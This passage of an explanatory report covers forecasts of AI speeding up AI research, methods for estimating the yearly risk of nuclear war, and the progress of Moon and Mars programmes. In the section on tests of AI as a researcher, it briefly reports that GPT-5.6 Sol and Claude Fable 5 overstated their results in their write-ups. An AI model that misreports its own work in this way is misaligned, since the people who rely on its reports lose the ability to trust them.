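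Only 17% of the simulations with Lifland's inputs accelerated as strongly as the model behind that scenario. In December 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo still expected much the same sequence of events, perhaps a year or two later than in the scenario.

### METR's investigation at Anthropic

The best evidence on how strong the loop is today comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent 11 weeks holding about 15 interviews and studying benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on computing power and staffing, and internal surveys. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

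The main measurement behind this is the 1.9-fold speed-up on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models gave 1.4. Anthropic's earlier models may have scored too low, making its recent progress look steeper than it was, or other companies may tune their models more closely to the benchmarks. The 1.4 figure is a good reason not to assume that the whole industry has doubled its pace.

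METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up, though other factors probably mattered a lot in late 2025. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. At the ends of METR's range, the same calculation gives 1.24 and 2.6. Zvi notes that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. The low end of METR's range is within what he expected, but the central estimate is far above it.

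Anthropic's staff report much larger effects on their own work. In informal polls and interviews, users of its most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with an older model. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that code per engineer has risen eightfold, but that this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

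A 12-fold gain for individuals and a twofold gain for the company could both be roughly right, because experiments still take time and chips, and a person may save hours on work that wasn't delaying the project. Staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, with some signs that it will soon do more on its own. METR saw no obstacle likely to stop further progress in the next 12 months, but its view of the obstacles changed several times as it received more data.

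METR submitted a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove anything that wasn't public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the decision in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He said that exactly what drives the speed-up is commercially sensitive, and that revealing it could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster.

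That is a serious reason, but an outsider would need the missing material to estimate $E$. Cunningham and colleagues list the growth of algorithmic efficiency inside the companies among the biggest unknowns, and the bottlenecks determine whether $r$ will fall. METR accepts that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR's own team was not unanimous. METR took no payment, but it needs companies' permission to do such work, and it acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticised redactions.

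### The forecasters' response

Five days after METR published, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their dates much earlier in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All of them now think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which could automate all white-collar work, will arrive before 2028, before a child born in 2026 turns 2. Both forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. In August, Kokotajlo, whose dates were the earliest, had given only a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029.

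They used several methods:

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how far it has automated research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research speed-up per point on the Epoch index | July or December 2027 |
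| Run the AI Futures Model and keep only the simulations that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

These dates agree closely, but the methods behind them are not independent. They rely heavily on METR's estimate, Anthropic's data, or what staff say about their own productivity, so a mistake in one source could shift several of the dates.

The February date needs particular caution. Before METR's report, even Kokotajlo's version of the model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026. Keeping only the simulations that reached 1.7 selects those with an unusually strong loop, in which AI then tends to advance fast. If the true figure is 1.24, the selection discards many simulations it should have kept. When the team also required simulations to match a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the predicted dates moved later.

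Lifland and colleagues wrote the update quickly and warn that it may contain modelling errors. They are also unsure why their earlier model was so far off. A large revision was reasonable, since the reported speed-up was very unlikely under that model. But METR's range is wide enough that the revision could be much too large.

Simpler models don't necessarily give earlier dates. In February 2026, Thomas Kwa published a model in METR's *Notes* that is based on the AI Futures Model but has only eight adjustable numbers. It predicted that AI would do 99% of AI research and development by about 2032. It doesn't take into account the findings of METR's report on Anthropic, which was published almost nine months later. OpenAI has set a target between these dates. According to The Indian Express, the company says it is making strong progress towards an AI researcher by March 2028.

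### Tests of AI as a researcher

A Superhuman AI Researcher would have to invent new methods as well as help people carry out theirs. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Epoch AI, October 2026) tested whether models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method, so their results are little evidence of whether they could have invented it.

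*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026) reports a similar weakness. AI agents did all the engineering on two unpublished research questions, but the researchers who had originally worked on those questions rejected both results.

*TasteVal* (October 2026), by Jaffe and Sherburn, points the other way. On eight open-ended AI research tasks, a model designed the experiments, a fixed coding agent ran them, and the model drew the conclusions. This separates research taste from coding skill. Jaffe and Sherburn found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 recruited experts. AI's efficiency on this measure has doubled about every three months since December 2025. At that rate, AI would have matched the best expert attempts only about three and a half months before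 it became 2.3 times as efficient.

The results are compatible if AI is very good at choosing the next experiment once someone has set the problem, but still poor at finding an approach nobody has tried. That would fit METR's finding that AI mostly helps people and can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. It would also explain how research could go twice as fast without AI being close to replacing the researchers.

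Neither test settles whether 2027 is realistic. Epoch AI set only one task, and the models it tested were weaker than the unreleased ones Anthropic's staff were using. The TasteVal experts were not necessarily as good as the top researchers at a leading company, whom a Superhuman AI Researcher would have to match. Epoch's test is closer to what that milestone requires, so it deserves more weight in judging how far AI still has to go. TasteVal is better evidence of how fast AI is improving. Nobody has yet measured how fast AI is getting better at inventing methods, but if it improves as quickly as it has at choosing experiments, the 15% score could soon be out of date.

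### How wide the forecasts are

The November forecasts for 2027 and 2028 concern AI that replaces researchers or matches top experts. Superintelligence comes later, and forecasters are much less certain of its date. In January 2026 Kokotajlo gave it a 10% chance of arriving by 2027, when a child born in 2026 turns 1, and a 10% chance of arriving after 2195, when that child would have turned 169.

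That range follows from how the loop works, even though Kokotajlo is known for early dates. In December 2025 he had put the chance of no AGI by 2050 at about 6%. If we combine the two forecasts, at least 4 percentage points of the 10% must come from futures in which AGI exists by 2050 but superintelligence doesn't arrive until after 2195. In such a future, either the loop fades or progress meets some limit that more computing power can't soon overcome.

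A median does not show this. Two forecasters could both give a median of 2032 for superintelligence, one because all their scenarios fall between 2029 and 2036, the other because progress accelerates in half of their scenarios, leading to superintelligence within five years, and slows for decades in the rest. New evidence that the loop is weak would move the first forecaster's median by a few years but could move the second's by half a century.

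The forecasters also disagree about whether the last steps go faster if AI automates coding early. In the AI Futures Model they usually do, because an assumption that AI improves quickly applies both before and after that point. Kokotajlo suspects the opposite could be true, because if automation comes late, companies will have built far more computing power by then, and AI could use it all at once.

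### A deliberate slowdown

All these early dates assume that companies keep going as fast as they can. To get an unconditional forecast, we need the probability of a slowdown, $q$, and the probability that the event happens by the chosen date with and without one:

$$P=(1-q)\,P_{\text{no slowdown}}+q\,P_{\text{slowdown}}$$

The middle of the November range is a 50% chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 without a slowdown. Suppose a slowdown would cut that chance to 10%. The overall probability is then 38% if a slowdown has a 30% chance of happening, and 26% if it has a 60% chance. The slowdown figures are invented, but they show that a forecaster can accept everything in the November update and still think such AI unlikely before 2028.

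The estimate of $q$ depends more on politics than on AI trends. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while Donald Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang disagreed, according to The Indian Express. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had said it would slow or pause only if rivals at or near the frontier verifiably did the same, Tom's Hardware reported. Each company may therefore prefer a joint slowdown to a race but keep racing because it can't check whether the others have slowed.

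The effect also depends on what the companies restrict. In Burtsev's model, limiting computing power or spending slows research but leaves $R$ unchanged, so a self-sustaining loop would continue more slowly. Restricting how much AI can contribute to research would reduce $R$. Requiring a new model to pass six months of safety checks before it can work on its successor would lengthen each turn of the loop, which limits how fast gains can multiply no matter how many chips a company has.

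If superintelligence came ten years late, a child born in 2026 might first see it at, say, 14 instead of 4, but the child's chance of living to see it would hardly change. Only a slowdown lasting most of the century, or a fading of the loop in which AI speeds up AI research, would change that chance much. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement because they expect a Superhuman AI Researcher so soon. If they persuade companies and governments to stop, nobody will be able to check whether it would have arrived in 2027.

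## How the probability of nuclear war is estimated

A nuclear war could start in any year, so forecasters try to estimate its yearly risk. Published estimates run from about 0.05% to more than 1%. Much of that range arises because some estimates are for a single detonation and others are for a full-scale war. A nuclear catastrophe, in which nuclear weapons kill at least 10 million people, would require many detonations or a few on very large cities. A full-scale nuclear war between major powers would almost certainly kill that many people, and a nuclear war between India and Pakistan could too.

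### From a yearly rate to a longer period

If the risk is $h$ each year, the chance of getting through one year without the event is $1-h$, and the chance of getting through $n$ years is $(1-h)^n$. The chance of at least one event is therefore

$$P=1-(1-h)^n$$

To turn a forecast for a whole period into a yearly rate, solve for $h$:

$$h=1-(1-P)^{1/n}$$

For example, a 5% chance over 21 years works out at 0.24% a year. Dividing 5% by 21 gives almost the same answer, but this shortcut fails when the total risk is large. Hellman (2012) notes in *Optional Reading on Risk Analysis and The Cuban Missile Crisis* that multiplying 1% a year by 100 years gives 100%, but the correct figure is about 63%.

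The formula keeps Hellman's assumption of a constant risk, but this usually causes only a small error. If nine years each carry a 0.1% risk and one crisis year carries a 10% risk, the chance of a war in those ten years is 10.8%. Using the average rate of 1.09% for every year gives 10.4%. So an estimator needs to know how often crises happen and how dangerous they are, but not when the next one will come.

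### What 81 years without nuclear use show

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a rule for estimating the probability of an event from a record like this. If the event has happened $k$ times in $n$ trials, the chance that it happens in the next trial is

$$\frac{k+1}{n+2}$$

With no wartime use in 81 years, this is 1/83, or about 1.2% a year.

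The rule starts by treating every yearly rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. Each quiet year then reduces the weight on high rates sharply and on low rates only slightly. After 81 quiet years, the weight on a rate $h$ is proportional to $(1-h)^{81}$, and the weighted average is 1/83.

This starting assumption inflates the answer. It gives a 50% chance of nuclear use in the first year, and few people would start that pessimistically. If someone instead started from an average of 1% a year, and held that view as firmly as if they had already seen 98 years without nuclear use, the same 81 years would lower their estimate to 1/181, or 0.55%.

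The rule also gives 1.2% for a nuclear catastrophe and 1.2% for a full-scale nuclear war, because neither has happened since 1945. These estimates can't all be right unless every use of a nuclear weapon leads to full-scale war. If 1.2% is about right for the use of one weapon, it is too high for the larger events.

Even for the use of a single weapon, putting 1.2% into the yearly formula overstates the risk over a long period. The formula gives a 45% chance of nuclear use within 50 years. Laplace's reasoning gives 50/132, or 38%, because each further year without nuclear use would be evidence that the true rate is low.

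Another way to use the record is to ask how likely 81 quiet years would be at different rates.

| Yearly rate | 0.1% | 0.3% | 1% | 3% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of 81 years without the event | 92% | 78% | 44% | 8% | 0.02% |

The decades without nuclear war are strong evidence against an annual probability of 10% and moderate evidence against 3%, but they barely help to distinguish 1% from 0.1%. In *Comments on NRC Study Mandated by Section 1674 of the FY2020 NDAA*, Hellman rejects 10% because he calculates that it would have given the world less than one chance in 500 of getting through 60 years without nuclear war.

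Survivors may underestimate past danger, though, because a war that killed everyone who might have studied it would leave nobody to count it. Suppose the true risk of full-scale war is 3% a year, and that after such a war there would be only a one-in-four chance of anyone making these calculations. Among possible histories in which someone makes them, 27% would contain no such war, compared with 8% of all possible histories. The absence of a full-scale war is then much weaker evidence against a 3% risk. At 10% a year, the share without a war would still be below 0.1%, even among histories in which someone makes the calculations. The correction is negligible for a single detonation, since almost everyone would survive to record it.

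Lists of close calls have a similar problem. In a chapter of the same book as Hellman's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, Andrew Bennett points out that known cases are a biased and incomplete sample because governments keep many records classified. The true number is presumably higher, so he thinks better lists could help set a lower bound on the risk.

### Multiplying along a chain of events

Engineers often estimate the risk of an accident that has never happened by breaking it into steps, finding out how often the early steps occur, and multiplying by the chance that each step leads to the next. Hellman illustrates this with the supersonic airliner Concorde, which had no fatal crash until July 2000, when a tyre burst, a piece of it ruptured a fuel tank and the fuel caught fire. Concorde's tyres had already been failing 10 to 100 times as often as those of ordinary airliners, and more than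 10% of the failures had pierced a fuel tank. An analyst could have combined these figures with data on fires in other aircraft and seen that the perfect record was misleading.

Hellman applied the method to nuclear war in 2008. He considered only crises over Cuba, and worked through four steps.

| Step | Estimate for the step | Yearly probability of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| Something happens that could cause a crisis over Cuba | 3 times in 50 years | 6% |
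| It causes a major crisis | 1 in 3 | 2% |
| Someone uses a nuclear weapon | 10% to 50% | 0.2% to 1% |
| The war becomes full-scale | 10% to 50% | 0.02% to 0.5% |

The three events were the placing of American missiles in Turkey from 1961, Ronald Reagan's threat in the 1980s to blockade Cuba again, and American plans for missile defence in eastern Europe. Only the missiles in Turkey led to a major crisis over Cuba. The first two steps are therefore equivalent to counting one such crisis in 50 years. Hellman now prefers to estimate the frequency of crises directly, because fewer estimates leave less room for error and unconscious bias.

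The last two steps are judgements. John F. Kennedy put the chance of war in 1962 between one in three and even, while his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, put it at one in 100. Hellman sets Bundy's figure aside because nobody in Washington knew that Soviet submarines near Cuba carried nuclear torpedoes, and Kennedy's advisers barely considered that the Soviets might have battlefield nuclear weapons on the island. According to a crew member, one submarine captain ordered his torpedo armed before others talked him down. Hellman thinks 25% is a reasonable estimate of the chance that it would have been fired.

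This is a good reason to think Bundy was too optimistic. But using his 1% would lower the bottom of the range for nuclear use tenfold, from 0.2% a year to 0.02%. It is also unclear whether the men meant a conventional war with the Soviet Union, the first use of a nuclear weapon or a full-scale nuclear exchange.

Hellman describes the result as a lower bound because the calculation leaves out every crisis that doesn't involve Cuba. His better-known figure of 1% a year covers all routes to a full-scale nuclear war and comes from a simpler argument. He considers only powers of ten and chooses 1% after ruling out the figures on either side. He thinks 10% is too high because no such war has happened so far. A figure of 0.1% would mean that current policies could continue for about 1,000 years before a war became likely, which he rejects. With one major crisis every 66 years, the world would go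 through about 15 crises in that time, and he thinks at least one would probably end in nuclear war.

The weak part of Hellman's argument is his case against 0.1%. If a crisis occurs every 66 years, a risk of 0.1% a year means that each crisis has a 6.6% chance of ending in full-scale war. Hellman's 2008 ranges for the last two steps give a chance of 1% to 25%, so 6.6% is well within them. He can rule out 0.1% only if crises are more dangerous than the lower part of his range implies, or if other routes to war add a good deal of risk. Over ten years he informally asked about 1,000 people, and the vast majority agreed that 10% was too high and 0.1% too low, but this is weak evidence about an event none of them has seen.

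In *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis*, Hellman (2022) compares the risk of nuclear war before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine to playing Russian roulette once every 15 years, and the risk during the war to playing it once a year. With a six-chamber revolver, the annual risk would rise from 1.1% to 17%, and four years at 17% would carry a 52% chance of nuclear war. If he means the comparison literally, the war has made the annual risk about 15 times as high, a far bigger increase than most specialists would accept.

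A fault tree extends the method from one chain to many, with each branch representing a separate route to war, such as a false alarm or a conventional war that escalates. When the risks are small, the total is close to the sum of the branches. If three independent routes had yearly risks of 0.3%, 0.2% and 0.1%, the total would be about 0.6%. The total will be too low if there is a route that nobody has thought of.

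Barrett, Baum and Hostetler built a model of this kind for inadvertent war between the United States and Russia, in which one side wrongly concludes that it is under attack and launches what it believes is a counterattack. The model uses the frequency of the emergency conferences that officers hold when a warning system reports a possible attack. In the *Appendix and Supplement* (2013) to their article, they warn that there is little public information about how often either country holds these conferences. The American counts they use for the early stages come from 1977 to 1983.

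No one has data for the final steps, since no alarm or crisis has ever led to a nuclear exchange. Hellman suggests using evidence from war games and from cases where non-nuclear deterrence failed, as in 1914. In 2018 the American general in charge of nuclear forces described a war game that ended in global nuclear war. Such games can reveal routes to war that planners have missed, but players may take risks they wouldn't take with real cities at stake.

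### What specialists and superforecasters expect

Researchers can also ask specialists for an overall probability instead of working out each step. The largest such study, *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024), is by the Forecasting Research Institute and the Open Nuclear Network, an organisation that works to reduce nuclear risk. In it, 110 experts and 41 superforecasters estimated the chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period by 2045, a century after Hiroshima.

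The experts needed at least five years' relevant experience, or two years and a relevant graduate degree. Williams and colleagues wrote directly to 514 people and advertised through professional networks. They also asked each contact to name two people who would largely agree with them about nuclear risk and two who would largely disagree. The participants answered one survey between March and May 2024 and another between June and August. They spent a median of nine hours on the two surveys and together wrote almost 750,000 words of explanation.

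| Group | Median | Middle half of answers | Median as a yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 experts | 5% | 1% to 18.5% | 0.24% |
| 41 superforecasters | 1% | 0.15% to 2.3% | 0.05% |
| 401 members of the public | 10% | 1% to 35% | 0.5% |

Hellman's 1% a year comes to 19% over the same 21 years, and about three-quarters of the experts gave a lower figure. His estimate is also for full-scale war, which is less likely than a catastrophe, so the gap between him and the typical expert is somewhat wider than these numbers show.

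Experts who gave high probabilities pointed to conflicts involving nuclear powers, the spread of nuclear weapons, new military technology and the decline of arms control. Some feared that disinformation or a misunderstanding could turn a crisis into a war. Those who gave low probabilities argued that deterrence has worked since 1945 and that most leaders are rational enough to avoid destroying their own countries. Some added that killing 10 million people would take a large exchange aimed at major cities, which they thought unlikely even if someone used a nuclear weapon.

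Participants thought a catastrophe was most likely to begin with a conflict between Russia and NATO. But they spread the risk fairly evenly across that conflict, the Korean Peninsula, India and Pakistan, China and the United States, and Israel and Iran. A forecast limited to Russia and the United States would leave out most of the risk they saw.

Participants also estimated how likely certain events were by 2030, and how much each would change their forecast of a catastrophe.

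| Event by 2030 | Experts' median probability | Change in the risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Fighting between Russia and the United States kills more than 500 in a year | 5% | 3.1 times |
| China invades Taiwan | 25% | 2.3 times |
| Iran acquires nuclear weapons | 25% | 1.5 times |
| Fighting between India and Pakistan kills more than 500 in a year | 20% | 1.4 times |
| Someone deliberately detonates a nuclear weapon, other than in a test | 1% | 4 times |

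The last row shows that the typical expert thinks one deliberate nuclear detonation before 2030 probably wouldn't lead to 10 million nuclear deaths by 2045. It would raise their forecast of such a catastrophe fourfold, from 5% to 20%. The median participant wouldn't change their forecast after an accidental detonation. About 15% of participants would lower it, because they think the shock might push governments to make their weapons safer.

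Since a catastrophe requires a detonation, these answers can also be used to check the main result. The superforecasters' medians for deliberate, inadvertent and accidental detonations by 2030 add up to 0.65%, or about 2.4% by 2045 if the rate stays the same. They thought a deliberate detonation would make a catastrophe 6.7 times as likely, which raises their estimate from 1% to 6.7%. Multiplying 2.4% by 6.7% gives a 0.16% chance of catastrophe by 2045, compared with their direct estimate of 1%. The same calculation for the experts gives about 2.3%, compared with their direct estimate of 5%.

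The mismatch is too large to treat 1% or 5% as precise, even though medians from separate questions don't have to fit together and some participants may expect the danger to grow after 2030. Individual participants also contradicted themselves. Williams and colleagues discarded fewer than 5% of the forecasts as incoherent, but the discarded forecasts came from 50 of the 151 participants.

It is hard to say whether experts or superforecasters deserve more trust. Superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on questions that resolved within six months, and no one will know the answer to this one until 2045. Williams and colleagues therefore asked everyone to predict the experts' median forecast, on the theory that people who do this well also tend to forecast events well. Superforecasters predicted it better than experts did. Among the experts, the least accurate third put the risk at a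 median of 25%, compared with 2% for the most accurate third. This is only weak evidence against high forecasts, because people who believe the risk is 25% will expect their colleagues to give high answers too.

The sample also included very few participants from eastern Europe or East Asia, although Russia, China and North Korea are central to the question. The survey was only in English. Most experts worked at universities or think tanks. Those with ties to government tended to give lower forecasts and those at advocacy groups higher ones, but there were too few of either to rule out chance.

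Earlier surveys gave higher rates for less severe events. Williams and colleagues list a 1997 survey in which 11 nuclear experts gave a median 29% chance that someone would use nuclear weapons in combat by 2047, or 0.68% a year. In 2005, when many feared nuclear terrorism, 79 security specialists gave a 20% chance of a nuclear attack within ten years, or 2.2% a year. In a 2015 poll, 50 specialists gave a median 5% chance of a nuclear conflict deadlier than the Second World War within 25 years. That is about 0.2% a year, close to the 2024 experts' rate for a catastrophe. The definition of the event therefore probably explains much of the difference between surveys.

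### Which policies might lower the risk

Williams and colleagues also asked participants how much each of six policies would reduce the chance of a catastrophe. Participants preferred a secure network that would let the leaders of all nuclear-armed states talk to one another in a crisis. The median expert thought it would cut the risk by 25%, and the median superforecaster by 15%. The participants' second choice was "failsafe reviews", in which each government looks for ways its own weapons or warning systems could cause an accidental or mistaken launch. Experts expected these reviews to cut the risk by 20%, and superforecasters by 10%.

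The other four were limits on AI in nuclear command systems, a ban on nuclear tests, a ban on producing material for weapons, and an end to the American president's power to order a launch alone. The median expert thought all six together would halve the risk, from 0.24% a year to about 0.12%. But 8% of the experts thought that limiting the president's power would increase the risk, because it could slow the response to an attack and weaken deterrence.

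The median expert gave governments a 15% chance of adopting the communications network, rising to 25% if a nonprofit had $500 million to promote it. A 15% chance of a 25% reduction in risk lowers the expected risk by less than 4%. Critics also noted that some governments have ignored the hotlines they already have, and that a better line doesn't remove the reasons for a conflict.

### How far experts disagree about escalation

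Participants in the 2024 study gave a single probability for the whole world over two decades. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) describes a pilot study that instead tested the chain method with experts. At three workshops in 2024, 36 participants, including nuclear specialists, regional experts and forecasters, considered imaginary crises set in 2029 between the United States and North Korea, Russia or China. Each workshop used four scenarios, all beginning with 25 deaths.

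Participants estimated the chance that the crisis would climb from each of these levels to the next:

1. Another 100 people die.
2. The adversary puts its nuclear forces on alert.
3. The adversary detonates a nuclear weapon in the region.
4. The United States uses a nuclear weapon.
5. The adversary uses nuclear weapons against an American state.

They could also give a probability for skipping levels. The third level includes a test or demonstration outside the adversary's territory, even if it kills nobody, so it covers more than the non-test detonations in the 2024 study.

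For one Chinese scenario, participants' highest and lowest estimates of the chance of reaching the top level were 20 orders of magnitude apart. If the scenario happened once a second, the average wait for an all-out nuclear war would be 11 seconds by one participant's figures and more than 2,000 times the age of the universe by another's.

Some of this comes from multiplication. Someone who gives each of the five steps a 10% chance gets one in 100,000 overall, while someone who gives each step 1% gets one in 10 billion, so a tenfold disagreement about each step becomes a 100,000-fold disagreement about the result. Williams and colleagues asked for a single overall figure, and people with no precise view probably chose a familiar number such as 1% or 5%, which may partly explain why their answers look closer together.

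But the Carnegie participants also disagreed about how a war would start. Each was fairly confident about one route, and on average they gave their chosen route a 70 to 75% probability if the crisis reached the top level. For every scenario, though, the group named between five and eight different routes as the most likely. Participants' areas of expertise made no difference to how dangerous they thought the crises were.

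Participants agreed more about what would follow the first use of a nuclear weapon. In about two-thirds of cases, their figures implied that the war would most likely stop after the adversary's first use, less likely go on to American use, and least likely reach all-out war. This fits the 2024 study, in which most participants expected the world to avoid a catastrophe after one detonation. Both results depend on leaders keeping control of a kind of war that nobody has fought.

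The Carnegie study can't provide a yearly rate because every scenario begins with a crisis already under way. Calculating one would mean multiplying its results by the number of such crises per year, and the estimates are too far apart for the product to mean much. The study is more useful for comparing the steps. In theory, preventing escalation after first use would reduce the risk of all-out war most, but participants struggled to suggest practical ways to do it. They also thought there was a 40 to 45% chance that an adversary's nuclear alert would come before another 100 people had died. The Carnegie researchers therefore recommend more work on preventing early alerts, which governments understand better because they have happened before.

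Governments already rely on estimates like these. According to the journalist Bob Woodward, American intelligence agencies estimated in autumn 2022 that there was a 50% chance Vladimir Putin would order the use of tactical nuclear weapons if Ukraine surrounded Russian troops in Kherson. This forecast covered limited use in one situation, so it is compatible with a much lower yearly chance of nuclear use in general, and an even lower chance of a catastrophe.

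### The Doomsday Clock and the polls

The Doomsday Clock, the best-known measure of nuclear danger, does not give a probability. On 27 January 2026, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists set it to 85 seconds to midnight, the closest it has ever been. In *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026), the Bulletin's board cites fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025, American and Israeli attacks on Iranian nuclear sites that June, and the approaching end of New START, the last major treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons. All of these came after the 2024 expert surveys, so specialists might well give higher figures today.

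The Clock's setting can't be converted into a yearly risk, because it doesn't refer to a particular period and midnight no longer stands for nuclear war alone. The board also considers climate change, biological threats and AI. According to the University of Chicago's *The Doomsday Clock, explained*, 18 experts now decide the setting after discussing the year's events. The artist who drew the first clock in 1947 put it at seven minutes partly because that looked good. A move from 89 seconds to 85 therefore shows that the board thinks the situation has worsened, but not by how much. The Clock stood further from midnight in 1962, the year of the Cuban missile crisis, than in 2018.

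Polls usually ask the public to rate the likelihood of nuclear war in words such as "fairly likely", which makes the results difficult to compare with forecasts. Williams and colleagues cite two online polls of American adults. On 28 February 2022, four days after Russia invaded Ukraine, 34% thought a nuclear war within ten years was very or fairly likely. By February 2024 the figure was 67%. Different companies ran the two polls, so some of the rise could come from differences in method.

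The 67% seems to conflict with the 2024 study, in which 401 members of the public gave a median chance of 10% for a catastrophe by 2045. But the study asked about a much deadlier event, and its participants had originally responded to advertisements aimed at people interested in world affairs. People also interpret the same words as very different probabilities. In a 2018 survey, readers took "a real possibility" to mean anything from 20% to 80%, so some of the people who told pollsters that a nuclear war was fairly likely may have meant a 20% chance.

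## How the prospects of settlements beyond Earth are estimated

Forecasts about people living beyond Earth concern four milestones: a crewed landing on Mars, a permanently staffed base on the Moon or Mars, a settlement where people have and raise children, and a self-sustaining settlement.

Forecasters estimate when people will live in settlements beyond Earth by starting from the dates that space agencies and companies announce. They then allow for delays like those in the past and consider which problems engineers and doctors still have to solve.

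### What became of the plans from 2017

Torres's article on Vice's site cited two NASA goals and one of Elon Musk's. NASA planned to have a robotic spacecraft move an asteroid into orbit around the Moon, where astronauts would visit it by 2025. It cancelled the mission in 2017, and no astronaut has been to an asteroid.

NASA could still meet its other goal of sending people to Mars in the 2030s. But in an October 2026 update on its plans, NASA (2026) gives no date for the first crewed mission to Mars, saying only that a lasting presence on the Moon will prepare for it.

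Musk's city on Mars "in our lifetimes" has no clear deadline, but the plan he presented in a September 2016 speech was to put people on Mars within a decade. That decade is over, and SpaceX has not yet sent even an empty Starship to Mars. Starship, the giant rocket it is developing for the journey, first reached orbit on 28 September 2026, ten years and a day after the speech, according to *SpaceX's Starship just turned 10 years old* (2026).

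### Where the programmes stand in late 2026

Artemis is NASA's programme to return astronauts to the Moon. In November 2022 NASA expected the third Artemis flight to land there, as Fortune (2022) reported. That flight is now a 14-day test in Earth orbit, due in 2027, in which four astronauts will practise docking with test versions of SpaceX's and Blue Origin's lunar landers. The landing has moved to the fourth flight, in 2028.

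NASA will choose between the landers only when tests show which is better, according to CBS News' *NASA says Artemis program adjustments improve shot at 2028 moon landing* (2026). It is also developing two options for the rocket's upper stage, so that one late supplier can't stop the mission. Geo News' *NASA Artemis III explained* (2026) reports that outside experts still doubt the 2028 date. In October 2025, the median Metaculus forecast for when someone from any country would next walk on the Moon was April 2029.

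SpaceX's biggest unsolved problem is refuelling. A Starship bound for the Moon or Mars has to fill its tanks in Earth orbit, from a depot that several tanker flights have stocked with extremely cold propellant. In 2024 SpaceX moved liquid oxygen between two tanks inside one ship, but by late October 2026 it had not moved any between two ships. Joseph Gonzalez, an aerospace professor who worked on Artemis for about a decade, considers this the most underrated gap in the project.

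Musk's dates are much more ambitious. In July 2026 he expected SpaceX to have astronauts on the Moon in two to three years, people on Mars within five, a self-sufficient city on the Moon within ten, and thousands of people on Mars in 10 to 12 (TMTPost, *马斯克绘太空蓝图*). He also hoped to take tens of thousands of people to the Moon within ten years. He admitted this was a rather outrageous number, since only about a dozen people have ever been there (Folk, 2026, *Elon Musk afirma que SpaceX enviará 'miles' de personas a la Luna*). SpaceX now puts the Moon first because Musk thinks a city there would be much faster to build than one on Mars (Zimmerman, 2026, *Elon Musk's plans to colonize space launches this year*).

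SpaceX was more careful in the prospectus for its June 2026 share sale. Fortune (2026) reports that the company gave no timeline for settling Mars, because the technology is new and unproven, but aims for uncrewed cargo flights as early as 2028. Investors can sue over a misleading prospectus, so it is probably a better guide to what SpaceX can promise than Musk's interviews are. Musk also has a financial incentive to settle Mars. Bloomberg's *SpaceX to Reward Musk for Mars Colony With 1 Million People* (2026) describes an award of a billion shares, which he receives in full only if SpaceX reaches a market value of $7.5 trillion and establishes a permanent Mars colony of at least a million people.

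China aims to land two astronauts on the Moon before 2030. Under the plan described in *China Presses Forward on Human Moon Landing Before 2030* (David, 2026), two Long March 10 rockets will separately launch a lander and a spacecraft with a crew of three. The lander and spacecraft will dock in lunar orbit, and two of the crew will then go down to the surface. China intends to fly each vehicle without a crew first.

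Engineers have tested the lander's landing and take-off and the spacecraft's escape system, and work on the launch site in Hainan is well under way, according to China Daily's *From Earth orbit to deep space* (2026). But the Moon rocket still has to make its verification flight. City News Service's *China plans 2-astronaut lunar landing before 2030* (2026) reports that Chinese organisations can propose experiments for the uncrewed lander until March 2027, so the lander is unlikely to fly soon. This schedule leaves little room for a serious failure before the 2030 deadline.

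### Adjusting an announced date for past delays

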